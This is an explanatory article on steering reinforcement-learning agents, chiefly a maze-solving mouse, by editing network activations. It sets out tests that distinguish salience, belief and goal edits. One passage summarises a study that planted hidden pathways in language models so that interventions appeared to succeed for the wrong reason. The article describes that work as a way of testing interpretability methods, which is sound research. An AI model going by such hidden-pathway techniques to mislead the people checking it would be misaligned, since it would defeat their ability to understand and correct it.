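# How to tell a salience edit from a goal edit in a steered agent: object, location and task tests

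## What salience, belief and goal edits each predict

Many artificial agents choose their actions with a neural network that has learned by trial and error. Researchers can change a few of the numbers inside such a network while it runs and make the agent head for a place they choose. The agent may then have a new goal, or a false belief about where its old target is, or it may be responding to a signal that makes one place stand out whatever is there. A single run rarely shows which, because the agent goes to the same spot in all three cases. Changing the surroundings or the task can reveal the difference. For instance, an agent with a false belief about its target should stop heading for the spot once the target is worth nothing to it.

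The network that chooses the agent's actions is called a policy network. It takes in an observation, such as a picture of a maze, and outputs a probability for each available action. It computes these probabilities in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by a set of weights, adds a set of offsets called biases, and usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. With ReLU, layer l computes h_l = ReLU(W_l h_(l−1) + b_l), where W_l holds the layer's weights and b_l its biases. The results, h_l, are the layer's activations. They change with the observation, whereas the weights and biases stay fixed after training.

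Image networks often arrange their activations in grids called channels, or feature maps. Each cell corresponds to a region of the image, so a high value in the top left cell relates to something near the top left of the image.

An activation edit changes a model's activations but not its weights. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) formalizes this as inserting a function g_l at layer l and running the remaining layers on its output, while W_l and b_l stay fixed. The function may add the same vector on every run, multiply some of the values, or overwrite a single cell.

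The best-known example is a simulated mouse that seeks cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the mouse's network, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16 cells about halfway through, or 32,768 activations in all. In eleven of these channels, high values track the cheese's location. When the researchers set one cell in channel 55, one of these eleven, to a large positive value, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze.

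### The dispute over belief and motivation

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues first described this work earlier in 2023, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. They presented channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. One commenter asked why, arguing that moving the cheese should change the agent's model of where the cheese is but not its desire for cheese. Channel 55 changes when the cheese moves, as the commenter would expect of a location model.

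Grietzer answered that several channels hold the cheese's location and that they seem to set off different computations, each of which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Grietzer therefore proposed thinking of each channel as a "perceptual gate" to its own computation. The post has some support for this. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 had a very different effect, apparently confined to certain parts of the maze. If all the channels were copies of one belief that the rest of the network used in one way, editing any of them should have about the same effect. Still, each channel carries a location, and the reader and Grietzer hardly disagree about that.

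A second member of the team took the broader view that changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location already counts as retargeting its motivation. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for a part of the network that draws the agent toward a target, and the target follows the cheese if there is any. Motivation has to be built from parts that are not themselves motivational, so anyone who looks closely at one part will be tempted to object that it only records where the cheese is.

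The reader accepted that motivation reduces to simple parts and that a changed belief can redirect behaviour, but still disagreed about control. The reader expected no dependable mapping, in an agent clever enough to make complicated plans, from a state of its world model to a kind of behaviour such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. Other parts of the agent might allow such control, and the reader wanted to keep the word "values" for them. The team member agreed that editing beliefs would not give this control, and said the purpose of the work was to understand how learned motivation is organised.

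So the two sides agreed on nearly all the facts about the maze agent but disagreed about what an edit to it would be useful for elsewhere. The distinction had also come up before the results were out, when the team invited forecasts. One forecaster gave about a 12 percent chance that researchers could change what the agent was trying to do without disturbing its general ability to solve mazes, and excluded edits that only changed where the agent perceives the cheese.

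Another reader, Linsefors, discussed a different edit, the cheese vector, in a comment collected in *All of Linda Linsefors's Comments + Replies*. This edit subtracts from the activations the difference that the presence of cheese makes to them. Linsefors was "pretty sure" that the agent then stops seeing the cheese. The same subtraction on the pixels of the input image would erase the cheese from the picture, and subtracting at later layers should have the same effect as long as the network is still mostly decoding the image. The layer at which this stops working would then be the layer by which the agent has begun to plan. Grietzer had independently suggested that the cheese vector blinds the agent to cheese in one part of the maze. Both are versions of the perceptual reading, on which an edit changes what the agent in effect sees at a place but not what it wants.

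In one experiment from the 2023 paper, Mini and colleagues recorded the values of the eleven cheese-tracking channels in one maze and wrote them into the network while it was working on another. They then checked the network's most probable action at the fork where the mouse must choose between the cheese and the top right corner, the region where the cheese always lay during training. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed that action in 40 percent of cases when the cheese lay in different places in the two mazes, and in 11 percent when it lay in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, though the 11 percent suggests that they also carry a little other information.

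The details favour the belief reading somewhat. In the paper's illustrations, the mouse went to the borrowed location when that location was near the top right corner and ignored it when it was far from the corner, which is how the unedited mouse tends to treat real cheese. A false belief about the cheese would produce this behaviour, but so would a plain pull toward the borrowed location that was too weak to outweigh the pull of the corner. To tell the two apart, we need to work out when each kind of edit would make the mouse behave differently from the other.

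### The attraction score and four models of an edit

The edited location is the place in the environment that corresponds to the changed activations. The attraction score measures how far the edit draws the agent there:

attraction score = P(agent reaches the edited location, with the edit) − P(agent reaches it, without the edit)

Both probabilities are for the same maze, starting point and object at the edited location. The score runs from −1 to +1. Zero means the edit made no difference, and a negative score means it kept the agent away.

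The subtraction is needed because an agent may pass through a place for reasons unrelated to the edit, but it does not remove every such confusion. *Policy Gradient Steering* trained a policy only to travel from a start square to a goal square, then introduced a preference between two routes. A square on the favoured route would earn a high attraction score even though the agent's destination had not changed. A dead end is a better edited location than a corridor because the agent would not pass through it on the way to somewhere else.

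Mini and colleagues used a related measure, the normalized path probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions that lead straight from the start to the chosen square. For a path of n steps, this is the nth root of the product of the n probabilities. An agent that makes the right move with probability 0.9 at each of ten steps gets a value of 0.9, though it completes the direct path only about 35% of the time. Taking the root makes near and far squares comparable. The attraction score uses the plain chance of arrival because it compares the same square with and without the edit.

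Predicting how an edit changes the score requires an account of what the agent would have done without the edit. Let an object's drive be a number for how strongly the agent approaches it (positive) or avoids it (negative). Suppose the mouse's ordinary drives are +2 for cheese, 0 for a neutral block and −2 for a hazard. Four simple models describe how an edit could change these drives.

Under the gain model, the edit multiplies whatever drive the object already evokes. Doubling turns d into 2d.

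Under the added attraction model, the edit adds the same attraction to a place whatever is there, so d becomes d + 3. Gain and added attraction are both salience edits, meaning that they make a place prominent regardless of what occupies it or what the task is.

Under the belief model, the edit makes the agent represent cheese as being at the edited location. If this belief overrides sight, its drive toward that location is the ordinary drive for cheese, +2, even when the location holds a block or a hazard.

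Under the goal model, the edit changes how strongly the agent pursues a particular object. If it raises only the drive for cheese, by 3, cheese goes to +5 and the other two stay the same.

Drives become probabilities once there is a rule for choosing. Let the mouse stand at a fork between the edited location and an alternative with a drive of zero, and let it take the branch to the edited location with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This is what a softmax, the usual last step of a policy network, gives for two options. Without an edit, the mouse then goes to cheese with probability 0.88, to a block with probability 0.50 and to a hazard with probability 0.12. The four models give these drives, with the attraction score in brackets:

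| Edit | Cheese at the place | Neutral block | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Gain, doubled | +4 (+0.10) | 0 (0.00) | −4 (−0.10) |
| Added attraction of 3 | +5 (+0.11) | +3 (+0.45) | +1 (+0.61) |
| Belief that cheese is there | +2 (0.00) | +2 (+0.38) | +2 (+0.76) |
| Goal edit, cheese raised by 3 | +5 (+0.11) | 0 (0.00) | −2 (0.00) |

### Telling the models apart

Cheese is a poor test object because the mouse already goes to it 88 percent of the time. No edit can add more than 0.12 to the score, and the scores for gain, added attraction and the goal edit are all within about 0.01 of one another. The block and the hazard are far more informative.

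A goal edit for cheese should leave the mouse as indifferent to blocks and as wary of hazards as before, so if the edit draws the agent to the place whatever is there, that counts against a goal edit for cheese. However, the agent's new goal could be to stand on that particular square. The contents of the square would then not matter to it, and its drive toward the square would look just like added attraction. The object swap can therefore count against a goal that concerns an object, but not against one that concerns the place itself.

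If an edit attracts the agent to every object, it could be either added attraction or a belief edit. Exact measurements can separate the two, because added attraction keeps the objects in their old order of preference (+5, +3, +1), while a belief that overrides sight makes them all equal. This difference is hard to see in the attraction scores, where the same extra pull of 3 gives +0.11 for cheese and +0.61 for a hazard. It is clearer in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equal the drives under the choice rule above. For three of the edits, plotting the drives with the edit against the drives without it gives a straight line. The line has slope 2 and passes through zero for gain, has slope 1 and an intercept of 3 for added attraction, and is flat at 2 for belief. A goal edit raises only the drive toward cheese, so cheese lies above the line with slope 1 through zero, and the other objects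 stay on it.

The flat line depends on the belief overriding sight, which is often doubtful. An edit to channel 55 alone leaves ten other channels following the real cheese, and it doesn't hide a visible hazard. If the pull of the imagined cheese instead adds to the pull of whatever the mouse sees, the drives become +4, +2 and 0. An added attraction of 2 would give the same drives, so no set of objects can separate the two explanations.

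Changing the task distinguishes a false belief from added attraction. Suppose cheese is worthless in the new task, so the agent's drive for cheese is zero, and a neutral block sits at the edited location. An agent that falsely believes cheese is there has no reason to go, however firm the belief. Added attraction still contributes its 3, and the attraction score stays at +0.45. Grietzer's gates should behave like the belief, provided that the new task switches off the cheese-pursuing computations behind them, because opening a gate to an inactive computation has no effect. The maze mouse cannot take the test in this form because its only input is the picture of the maze, and no part of the picture sets the task.

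In the gain model, making a place more salient does not necessarily make it more attractive, which the everyday sense of "salient" obscures. Doubling the gain leaves the drive toward a neutral block at zero and changes the drive toward a hazard from −2 to −4, so the mouse avoids the hazard more strongly. Someone who says that an agent approached an empty square because the edit made it salient must therefore mean that the edit added attraction, or assume that the agent already liked the square somewhat. Psychologists who study reward in animals use "incentive salience" for prominence that does attract, which is a narrower notion than gain.

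The arithmetic of an edit does not show whether it produces added attraction or gain, because the effect depends on how later layers use the edited activations. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) uses edits that both multiply and add. A small steering network picks a multiplier and an offset at each moment for selected internal features of a robot's controller, while the controller itself stays fixed. Suppose the later layers compute a drive by multiplying the prominence of a place, normally 1, by the value of the object there. Adding 1 to the prominence then doubles every drive, so an additive edit has produced gain. If instead some activation contributes a constant pull of 3 toward a place, doubling that activation adds 3 to the drive there whatever the object, so a multiplicative edit has produced added attraction.

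Some edits do not target a specific location. A later follow-up to *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, reports that its agent selects targets by spatial gating. Strongly negative activations mark the regions of interest and become much more positive as the agent collects what is there. Adding the same amount to every cell of a channel was enough to redirect the agent completely. Such an edit has no edited location and therefore no attraction score, so a researcher has to classify it by comparing how often the agent goes to each kind of object with and without the edit.

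## Making the edit and checking that it steers the agent

Attraction scores can distinguish the four models only if the edit changes where the agent goes and leaves it able to navigate. The 2023 maze mouse is a useful example because its researchers described the edit in detail and ran some of the necessary checks.

Mini and colleagues took the mouse's network from Langosco and colleagues, who had trained fifteen such networks, each with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so its output is also a grid. During this network's training, the cheese was somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares, and reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the run.

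At every step the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right and for staying put. It has no memory, so its output depends only on the current picture. The mazes sit on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, and walls fill any space a smaller maze leaves. The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares.

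The mouse learned to head for the top right corner as well as for cheese. In 5,239 mazes where the paths to the corner and the cheese diverged, it reached the cheese about 71 percent of the time. An edit meant to draw the mouse somewhere else therefore competes with its tendency to go to the corner, and to the cheese if there is any.

### The edit, step by step

The edit goes as follows:

1. Choose a free square, for example the one at column 20, row 10 of the game grid.
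2. Find the matching cell in channel 55. The channel has 16 cells where the game grid has 25 squares, so multiply both coordinates by 16/25. This gives 12.8 and 6.4, or roughly column 13, row 6.
3. Give the network the picture and let it compute as usual up to the layer that contains channel 55.
4. Overwrite the chosen cell with +5.5 and leave the other 32,767 activations alone.
5. Run the remaining layers, read off the five action probabilities and draw an action. Repeat the edit at the next step, because the network computes all its activations afresh from the new picture.

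Each cell covers about 1.6 squares in each direction, so the edited location is uncertain by about a square. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a later agent that avoids this problem. The agent is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The board and the network's internal grids are both 8 by 8, so every square has its own cell.

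They also checked that each cell holds information about its own square. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to predict whether the agent would later step onto a given square and from which side. A probe that read only the square's own cell did almost as well as one that read the surrounding 3 by 3 patch. The researchers could then steer the agent by changing the plans stored in these cells. Comparing single-cell and patch probes would be worthwhile in any agent before trusting a map from cells to places.

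Mini and colleagues tried a range of strengths and picked +5.5 by hand on a single maze. Channel 55 normally reaches about 0.6 where the cheese is and stays around −0.2 elsewhere, so the edited value is about nine times the natural one. They also tried overwriting the whole channel with −0.2 everywhere except for a high value at the target. This steered the mouse about as well and made it slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because it erased that channel's record of where the cheese was.

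Other versions of the edit changed more channels. One version set the matching cell to +1.0 in all eleven cheese-tracking channels, and another set it to +2.3 in the seven that the team considered most effective.

### What the retargetability scores measure

Mini and colleagues compared these edits using the normalized path probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path. For a path of four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.324, and its fourth root gives a score of about 0.75. An agent that chose among the five actions at random would score 0.2 on a path of any length.

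The researchers first removed the cheese from the mazes to reduce variance, so the edit had to compete with the corner but not with real cheese. They then aimed the edit at each free square in turn, computed the score for the path to that square and coloured the square by its score, producing what they call a retargetability heatmap. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average score over all free squares was 0.647 for the channel 55 edit and 0.695 for the edit to all eleven channels.

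Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The researchers concluded that the network also has cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. This is plausible, but the edits' artificial values may explain part of the difference, since real cheese produces natural activations in every channel at once.

Control also weakened with distance from the path between the mouse's starting corner and the top right corner. With the seven-channel edit, the average score fell from about 0.9 for squares on that path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away. The mouse was also harder to control in larger mazes. In some mazes the channel 55 edit did not change the mouse's most probable route, although it shifted the probabilities along the way.

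None of these scores is a success rate. If the mouse has a 0.647 probability of moving correctly at each of ten steps, it walks the whole path without a wrong step only about 1.3 percent of the time. At 0.695 the figure is 2.6 percent, so a modest gain in the score doubles that chance.

The score can also look respectable when the mouse nearly always goes wrong at one fork. Nine easy steps at 0.9 and one fork at 0.01 give a score of 0.57, but the mouse walks this path directly only about four times in a thousand. In a corridor, the score can instead understate how well the mouse does. A mouse that steps forward with probability 0.647 and otherwise stays put will always reach the end, taking about fifteen steps on average in a corridor of ten.

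The attraction score therefore needs real arrival probabilities. One member of the team guessed, without running the numbers, that an edit to about eleven activations would bring the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about half the time and to the bottom right about 14 percent of the time. There is no need to guess, because a network without memory allows an exact calculation:

1. Run the edited network once with the mouse on each free square.
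2. Record the results in a matrix M, whose entry M_ij is the probability of moving from square i to square j in one step.
3. Treat the target as a square the mouse never leaves, and do the same for any cheese, since reaching it ends the run.
4. Compute M^T, the matrix multiplied by itself until it covers T steps. Its entry for the start and the target is the probability of arriving within T steps.

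Doing this again without the edit and subtracting gives the attraction score.

### How a faulty edit can imitate a real one

An edit that merely damages the agent can still give an orderly pattern of scores. In the fork example from the previous section, the unedited mouse goes to cheese with probability 0.88, to a neutral block with 0.50 and to a hazard with 0.12. Three kinds of fault would give these attraction scores:

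| Fault | Cheese | Neutral block | Hazard | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse picks a branch at random | −0.38 | 0.00 | +0.38 | A belief that the place is empty |
| The mouse never arrives anywhere | −0.88 | −0.50 | −0.12 | Strong repulsion from the place, whatever is there |
| The edit adds an attraction of 10 | +0.12 | +0.50 | +0.88 | A belief that something irresistible is there |

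Before changing the object, the location or the task, a researcher should check the baseline, the strength of the edit, the effect of random edits, the agent's navigation and the range of its activations.

Each square needs its own baseline, measured on the unedited agent with the same object in place. Without one, the mouse's visits to a square on its usual route to the corner would look like attraction added by the edit.

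Dead ends make better test squares than corridors, but for the maze agent they should be close to the path to the corner, where the edit still has some control over the agent's route.

Mini and colleagues accounted for the baseline by dividing the edited score by the unedited one. The ratio was above 1 at every distance from the path to the corner, so the edit always helped somewhat, though not necessarily enough to test. For example, raising the score from 0.30 to 0.36 gives a ratio of 1.2. Over ten steps, that raises the chance of a direct walk from about 6 in a million to 37 in a million, so the attraction score might still be practically zero.

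A **dose curve** plots the effect of an edit against its strength. If the edit is too weak, every score is close to zero, and a real attraction looks like no effect. If it is too strong, the mouse goes to everything almost every time, so the arrival counts no longer show the differences between objects that distinguish added attraction from belief. A researcher should start near the channel's natural value, increase the strength in steps, and run the later tests at a strength where the mouse's choices still vary.

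The key-collecting agent in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* shows why an edit should be tested at more than one strength. The agent was placed in a cross-shaped maze with three keys and a gem in the four arms, and the edit added the same number to every activation in a layer. With nothing added, the agent went for the blue key first 93 percent of the time. In one of the later convolutional layers, adding 4.8 sent it to the green key 94 percent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52 percent of the time. As the additions or subtractions became extreme, the agent more often collected nothing.

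In an earlier layer, adding 0.30 brought the agent to the red key 75 percent of the time. Adding 0.40 unexpectedly raised trips to the gem to 12 percent. Someone who tried only 0.30 would have reported an edit for the red key and missed how quickly the effect changes with the amount added.

If an edit gives the mouse a false belief about cheese, the curve should level off at about the attraction of real cheese once the belief is complete. If the edit adds attraction instead, the curve has no such ceiling. The effects of the maze edits stayed below that level, which fits both accounts.

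It is also safer to choose the strength on mazes outside the test. The maze team chose theirs on a single maze, which can hardly distort an average over many, but that strength may work poorly on the other mazes. *Policy Gradient Steering* chose its strengths on separate validation data.

The mouse might change course simply because an edit disturbed its network. To test this for the cheese vector, the edit that subtracts the effect of seeing cheese, the maze team added random numbers of similar magnitude to the same activations. The policy became somewhat incoherent. With the cheese vector, the mouse had headed purposefully for the corner, so that edit was doing more than disturbing the network.

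That control involved the whole layer, however, so it shows little about changing a single cell. A closer control for the channel 55 edit would be to write +5.5 into the same cell of randomly chosen channels that do not track cheese. Writing +5.5 into other cells of channel 55 would instead test whether the mouse follows the edit to different locations.

In the gridworld of *Policy Gradient Steering*, the policy chose between two routes to the same goal, and random edits did no harm but failed to steer it. The unedited policy took the upper route with probability 0.43. A random edit raised this to 0.45, and the study's own method raised it to 0.82. Three existing steering methods did little better than the random edit, with probabilities between 0.41 and 0.49. A small shift like the one to 0.49 would be hard to interpret without the baseline and the random control.

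"Equal size" can mean two things. Two edits may change the activations by the same amount and still differ greatly in how much they change the agent's actions, because later layers are more sensitive in some directions than in others. *Policy Gradient Steering* has a formula that fixes the second quantity. For an edit in direction v, it sets the strength to

α = √(2ε / (vᵀFv))

Here ε is the permitted change in the action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. The Fisher matrix F measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to small changes in each direction, so a direction with strong effects gets a small α. The study used this formula to compare its method with other ways of adapting a policy. It would work equally well for matching a random edit to a real one, as long as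 the changes are small. Ideally, a random control should match the real edit in both ways.

If the edit damages the mouse's ability to navigate, the test results can mislead. A mouse that can no longer follow a corridor will not reach the edited location even if the edit attracts it strongly. A mouse that wanders will sometimes reach a nearby square by chance, whatever is on it, which looks like a salience edit. Recording how often the mouse arrives anywhere at all and how long its routes are helps to detect these problems.

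In the gridworld, the average path grew only from 4.36 to 4.54 steps when the edit favoured the upper route, so the edit changed the policy's preferred route without disrupting its ability to navigate. For the maze mouse, a researcher could place the edit in one branch and watch how the mouse moves through plain corridors elsewhere, where only one direction makes sense. If the mouse starts to hesitate there, the edit has done more than redirect it.

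**Values inside the normal range.** The value +5.5 is far above anything channel 55 normally produces. Later layers never received such values in training and may respond to them in ways unrelated to cheese. For example, an unnaturally large value might create a constant pull toward the place even if the channel normally encodes where the cheese is. The tests would then correctly detect added attraction for this edit but would provide little evidence about what the channel normally does.

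Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three popular kinds of intervention on language models all pushed activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, the layer's output does not change. Other shifts, termed pernicious in the paper, switch on hidden pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and may even produce the behaviour that the experimenter hoped to see.

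An edit can produce an abnormal combination of activations even when each one stays within its own normal range. Grant and colleagues give the example of two activations whose normal values fill a circle of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both normal, but combining the first value of one with the second value of the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. Editing one cell of one channel carries the same risk. Even if the edited cell had a natural value of 0.6, the ten other cheese-tracking channels would still indicate that the cheese was somewhere else, or that there was none.

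Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well researchers can detect such cases. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts, then ran about 1.4 million interventions. They could switch the pathways off, so they knew which interventions had succeeded only because of the pathways.

Distance from normal activations at the place of the edit, the obvious warning sign, did not identify false successes. On a pronoun-choice task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at telling false successes from genuine ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The false successes were, if anything, closer to normal than the genuine ones.

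A test further downstream did better. Liu and Chen forced each unit in the later layers back into the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or more when the hidden pathway pushed individual units out of range. The score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when each unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

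They also found that searching for edits that work tends to turn up the wrong ones. When they used an optimiser to find successful edits on the pronoun task, planted pathways of the more visible kind supplied most of the decision in 81 to 100 percent of its successes. Trying a few strengths by hand is a much weaker search, but this finding is still a reason not to pick a strength only because it steers best. But in two families of unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity in individual units, so hidden pathways of this kind may be rare in practice.

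This evidence all comes from language models, but the downstream test should also work on the maze mouse. A researcher could record the later layers' activations while the mouse turns left at a fork toward real cheese, then keep those activations within the recorded ranges while applying an edit meant to make it turn left. If the mouse no longer turns, the edit was relying on activity that ordinary cheese-seeking does not produce.

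An easier check is to repeat the experiment with smaller values. The eleven-channel edit steered the mouse better than the channel 55 edit with a value of +1.0 instead of +5.5, which suggests that steering doesn't require such a large value. Copying the activations from another maze, as in the 200-maze experiment, keeps every value natural, although the combination may still be new to the network. If the mouse responds to different objects in the same way under all three edits, the unnatural size of +5.5 probably doesn't explain its responses. In the key-collecting agent, most of the successful single-cell edits worked only at values above the 99.9th percentile of the normal range, so using smaller values would often leave no steering effect to test.

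## Changing the object at the edited location

An object swap changes what is at the edited location while keeping the location and the edit fixed. The full test uses five conditions: the agent's usual target, an object it knows but does not want, an object it has never encountered, a hazard, and nothing. If the edit draws the agent to the location in all five, it probably adds attraction or creates a false belief about what is there. If the effect differs between conditions, the differences show how the edit changes the agent's response to objects.

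### Running an object swap

For the maze mouse, the procedure would be:

1. Pick a dead end near the mouse's usual route, where the edit has some control, and fix the maze, the starting square and the strength of the edit.
2. Make five pictures of the maze that differ only in what the dead end contains.
3. Shrink the pictures to the size the network receives and check that each object is still visible.
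4. For each picture, calculate the probability that the mouse reaches the dead end, with the edit and without it.
5. Convert these ten probabilities to log-odds and plot the edited values against the unedited ones.
6. Do the same in many other mazes, in case the first one is unusual.

Researchers can easily forget to check that the new object is visible to the network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking maze pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, the size the mouse's network receives, erased line-shaped objects about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. An erased object leaves an apparently empty square, so a researcher who missed this would be mixing trials where the object is visible with trials where it isn't.

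The mouse's run ends when it reaches the cheese, but the mouse could walk over a harmless block and carry on. To treat all the conditions alike, the calculation should stop when the mouse first reaches the edited location, whatever object is there.

Testing with the target itself, the cheese, is uninformative in mazes where the mouse nearly always goes to it, but there are many mazes where it doesn't. Suppose that at one fork the mouse takes the cheese branch with probability 0.30, because the corner's pull of 2.85 outweighs the cheese's pull of 2. An edit that makes the mouse believe cheese is there changes nothing, because the mouse already believes it. Doubling the drive toward cheese raises the probability to 0.76. An added attraction of 3 raises it to 0.90, as does a goal edit of the same size. The target condition can therefore separate a belief edit from the others, provided that the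 mouse had already noticed the cheese.

**A known but unwanted object** is supposed to have a drive of zero, but that needs checking. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on an agent that picked up a useless key in 17 percent of runs. When the key lay on one of two paths, the agent picked it up 67.3 percent of the time. If we count an even split as no preference, the key has a drive of 0.72. A gain edit that doubled this drive would raise the pickup rate to 81 percent, for an attraction score of +0.14. Someone who assumed the key was neutral would mistake this increase for added attraction.

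**If the edited square is empty**, a gain edit has no object's drive to multiply. The unedited agent will still cross the square sometimes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens by placing an invisible object in their small mazes, and their agents stepped on it about 20 percent of the time on the way to the visible target.

**A novel object.** An unfamiliar object shows whether the edit depends on what the agent has learned about the object, but it may not be neutral either. In the same mazes, an agent that wants only one of two objects should reach it first only about 80 percent of the time, because it sometimes touches the other by accident. Some agents trained to reach a red line exceeded 80 percent when the other object was a blue or green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have perceived the unfamiliar lines as walls. A gain edit would make such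 an agent avoid the lines even more.

If the object at the edited location is a hazard, an edit that increases gain should make the agent avoid it more strongly, while an edit that adds attraction or a false belief about cheese should make the agent approach it. A later section describes how brain stimulation drew rats to a rod that gave them electric shocks.

The maze mouse has never met a hazard, so testing with one would require a different agent. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that could serve. It plays CoinRun, a platform game in which it must dodge enemies and traps to reach a coin. According to Mini and colleagues, Hilton's team found small edits that blinded the agent to chosen objects. Blinding is like gain with a multiplier of zero, so it should make the agent less likely to approach a coin and more likely to walk into an enemy.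 Someone who tested only the enemy might think the edit had made enemies attractive.

### What the maze experiments cover

Mini and colleagues removed the cheese before making their retargetability heatmaps, so the heatmaps only show the edit's effect at empty squares. The edit still drew the mouse to those squares, which is evidence against the idea that it only amplifies an existing signal, because an empty square has no cheese signal to amplify.

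Empty squares are not all neutral to this mouse, which likes those on the way to the top right corner. The edit worked best near that route, as we would expect if it multiplied an existing preference. But multiplying should also make the mouse avoid disliked squares more strongly, and the edit helped, on average, at every distance from the route.

The heatmaps cannot distinguish a false belief from added attraction. If an empty square has a drive of zero, a false belief that it holds cheese worth 2 and an added attraction of 2 both bring the mouse there with probability 0.88. The researchers also tried the edit in mazes with real cheese, but the cheese was elsewhere, so the edited square was still empty.

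A different edit, the cheese vector, provides some evidence about the target condition. This vector is the difference that the presence of cheese makes to a layer's activations. Mini and colleagues added it in mazes that already had cheese in the matching place, and the mouse became no more likely to move toward the cheese. Grietzer suggested that a stronger signal may have no effect if the network already detects the cheese perfectly well.

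This fits the belief model. Gain and added attraction both predict an increase, which was possible because the mouse does not always choose the cheese over the corner. But the two edits could work differently, since adding the cheese vector roughly doubles a natural signal across a whole layer, while the channel 55 edit raises one activation far above its natural value.

No later study appears to have placed other objects on the mouse's edited square. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) varied the presence and position of the cheese in the same maze network, without editing the activations. They also made saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture influences the network's output. In one maze, the map showed a strong influence near the cheese, yet the mouse moved the opposite way, toward the corner, so an object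 can strongly influence the output without attracting the mouse.

Researchers could run only part of the test on the mouse, because its training mazes contained only walls, floor, cheese and the mouse, so any other object would be novel. To run the remaining conditions, they would have to train an agent in an environment with both harmless and harmful objects.

The training method in Brown and Young (2026), *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, would supply the harmless kind of object. They trained 298 maze agents to seek objects of particular colours and shapes, many with a second object present that gave no reward. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with shapes that no agent had encountered. For each pair, they ran 100 mazes and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

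For the 108 agents trained without the second object, the researchers tested whether a single score per object could explain the choices. Their model uses the choice rule from the fork example, with the difference between the two objects' scores in place of the drive. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would favour in the rest, and were right 89.7 percent of the time.

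So it seems reasonable to give each object a single score, even an object the agent has never encountered. But the 89.7 percent figure measures only which object the agent favours, and telling gain from added attraction requires knowing how strongly the agent favours it. For an object swap, a researcher could fit one set of scores without the edit and another with it, then check that both sets predict the actual probabilities well.

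### The key-collecting agent

The closest thing to an object swap on an edited network comes from the key-collecting agent described earlier, from a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town. The agent plays Heist, a maze game from the same family as the mouse's, in which it must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. Its network has five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the mouse's.

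In the thesis, the researchers first swapped objects without editing the network. The agent walked down a T-shaped maze once, and at every step they placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of the arm and recorded the activations. The same channels responded to all four objects but at different levels. In two of the later layers, the correlation between the channels' activity for different objects averaged 0.96 and 0.93. The network thus seems to distinguish the objects largely by the size of the activations and has no separate channel for the green key.

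Strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 as the agent emptied the maze.

**Clamping a region to zero.** To test whether the negative values guide the agent, the researchers clamped the activations to zero in chosen regions and left the maze unchanged. In the cross-shaped maze, the unedited agent nearly always took the blue key first. When they clamped three of the four arms, the agent went to the green key in the remaining arm. Clamping redirected the agent to an unclamped region in every test.

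They then shuffled the objects among the arms, and the agent avoided a clamped arm whichever object was in it. They also removed channels from the edit one after another and found a set of 13 out of 32 that was enough to keep the agent out every time. Removing one more channel could lower the success rate by up to 25 percent.

We should expect some of this indifference to the object, because overwriting a region with zeros erases the edited channels' information about the object there. If the clamp covered every channel in a layer, later layers would receive nearly the same values for that arm whatever it held. The result with 13 channels is more informative because the agent stayed away even though the other 19 channels still contained information about the object. Swapping the object in the maze mouse experiment would be informative for the same reason, since the channel 55 edit overwrites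 only one activation.

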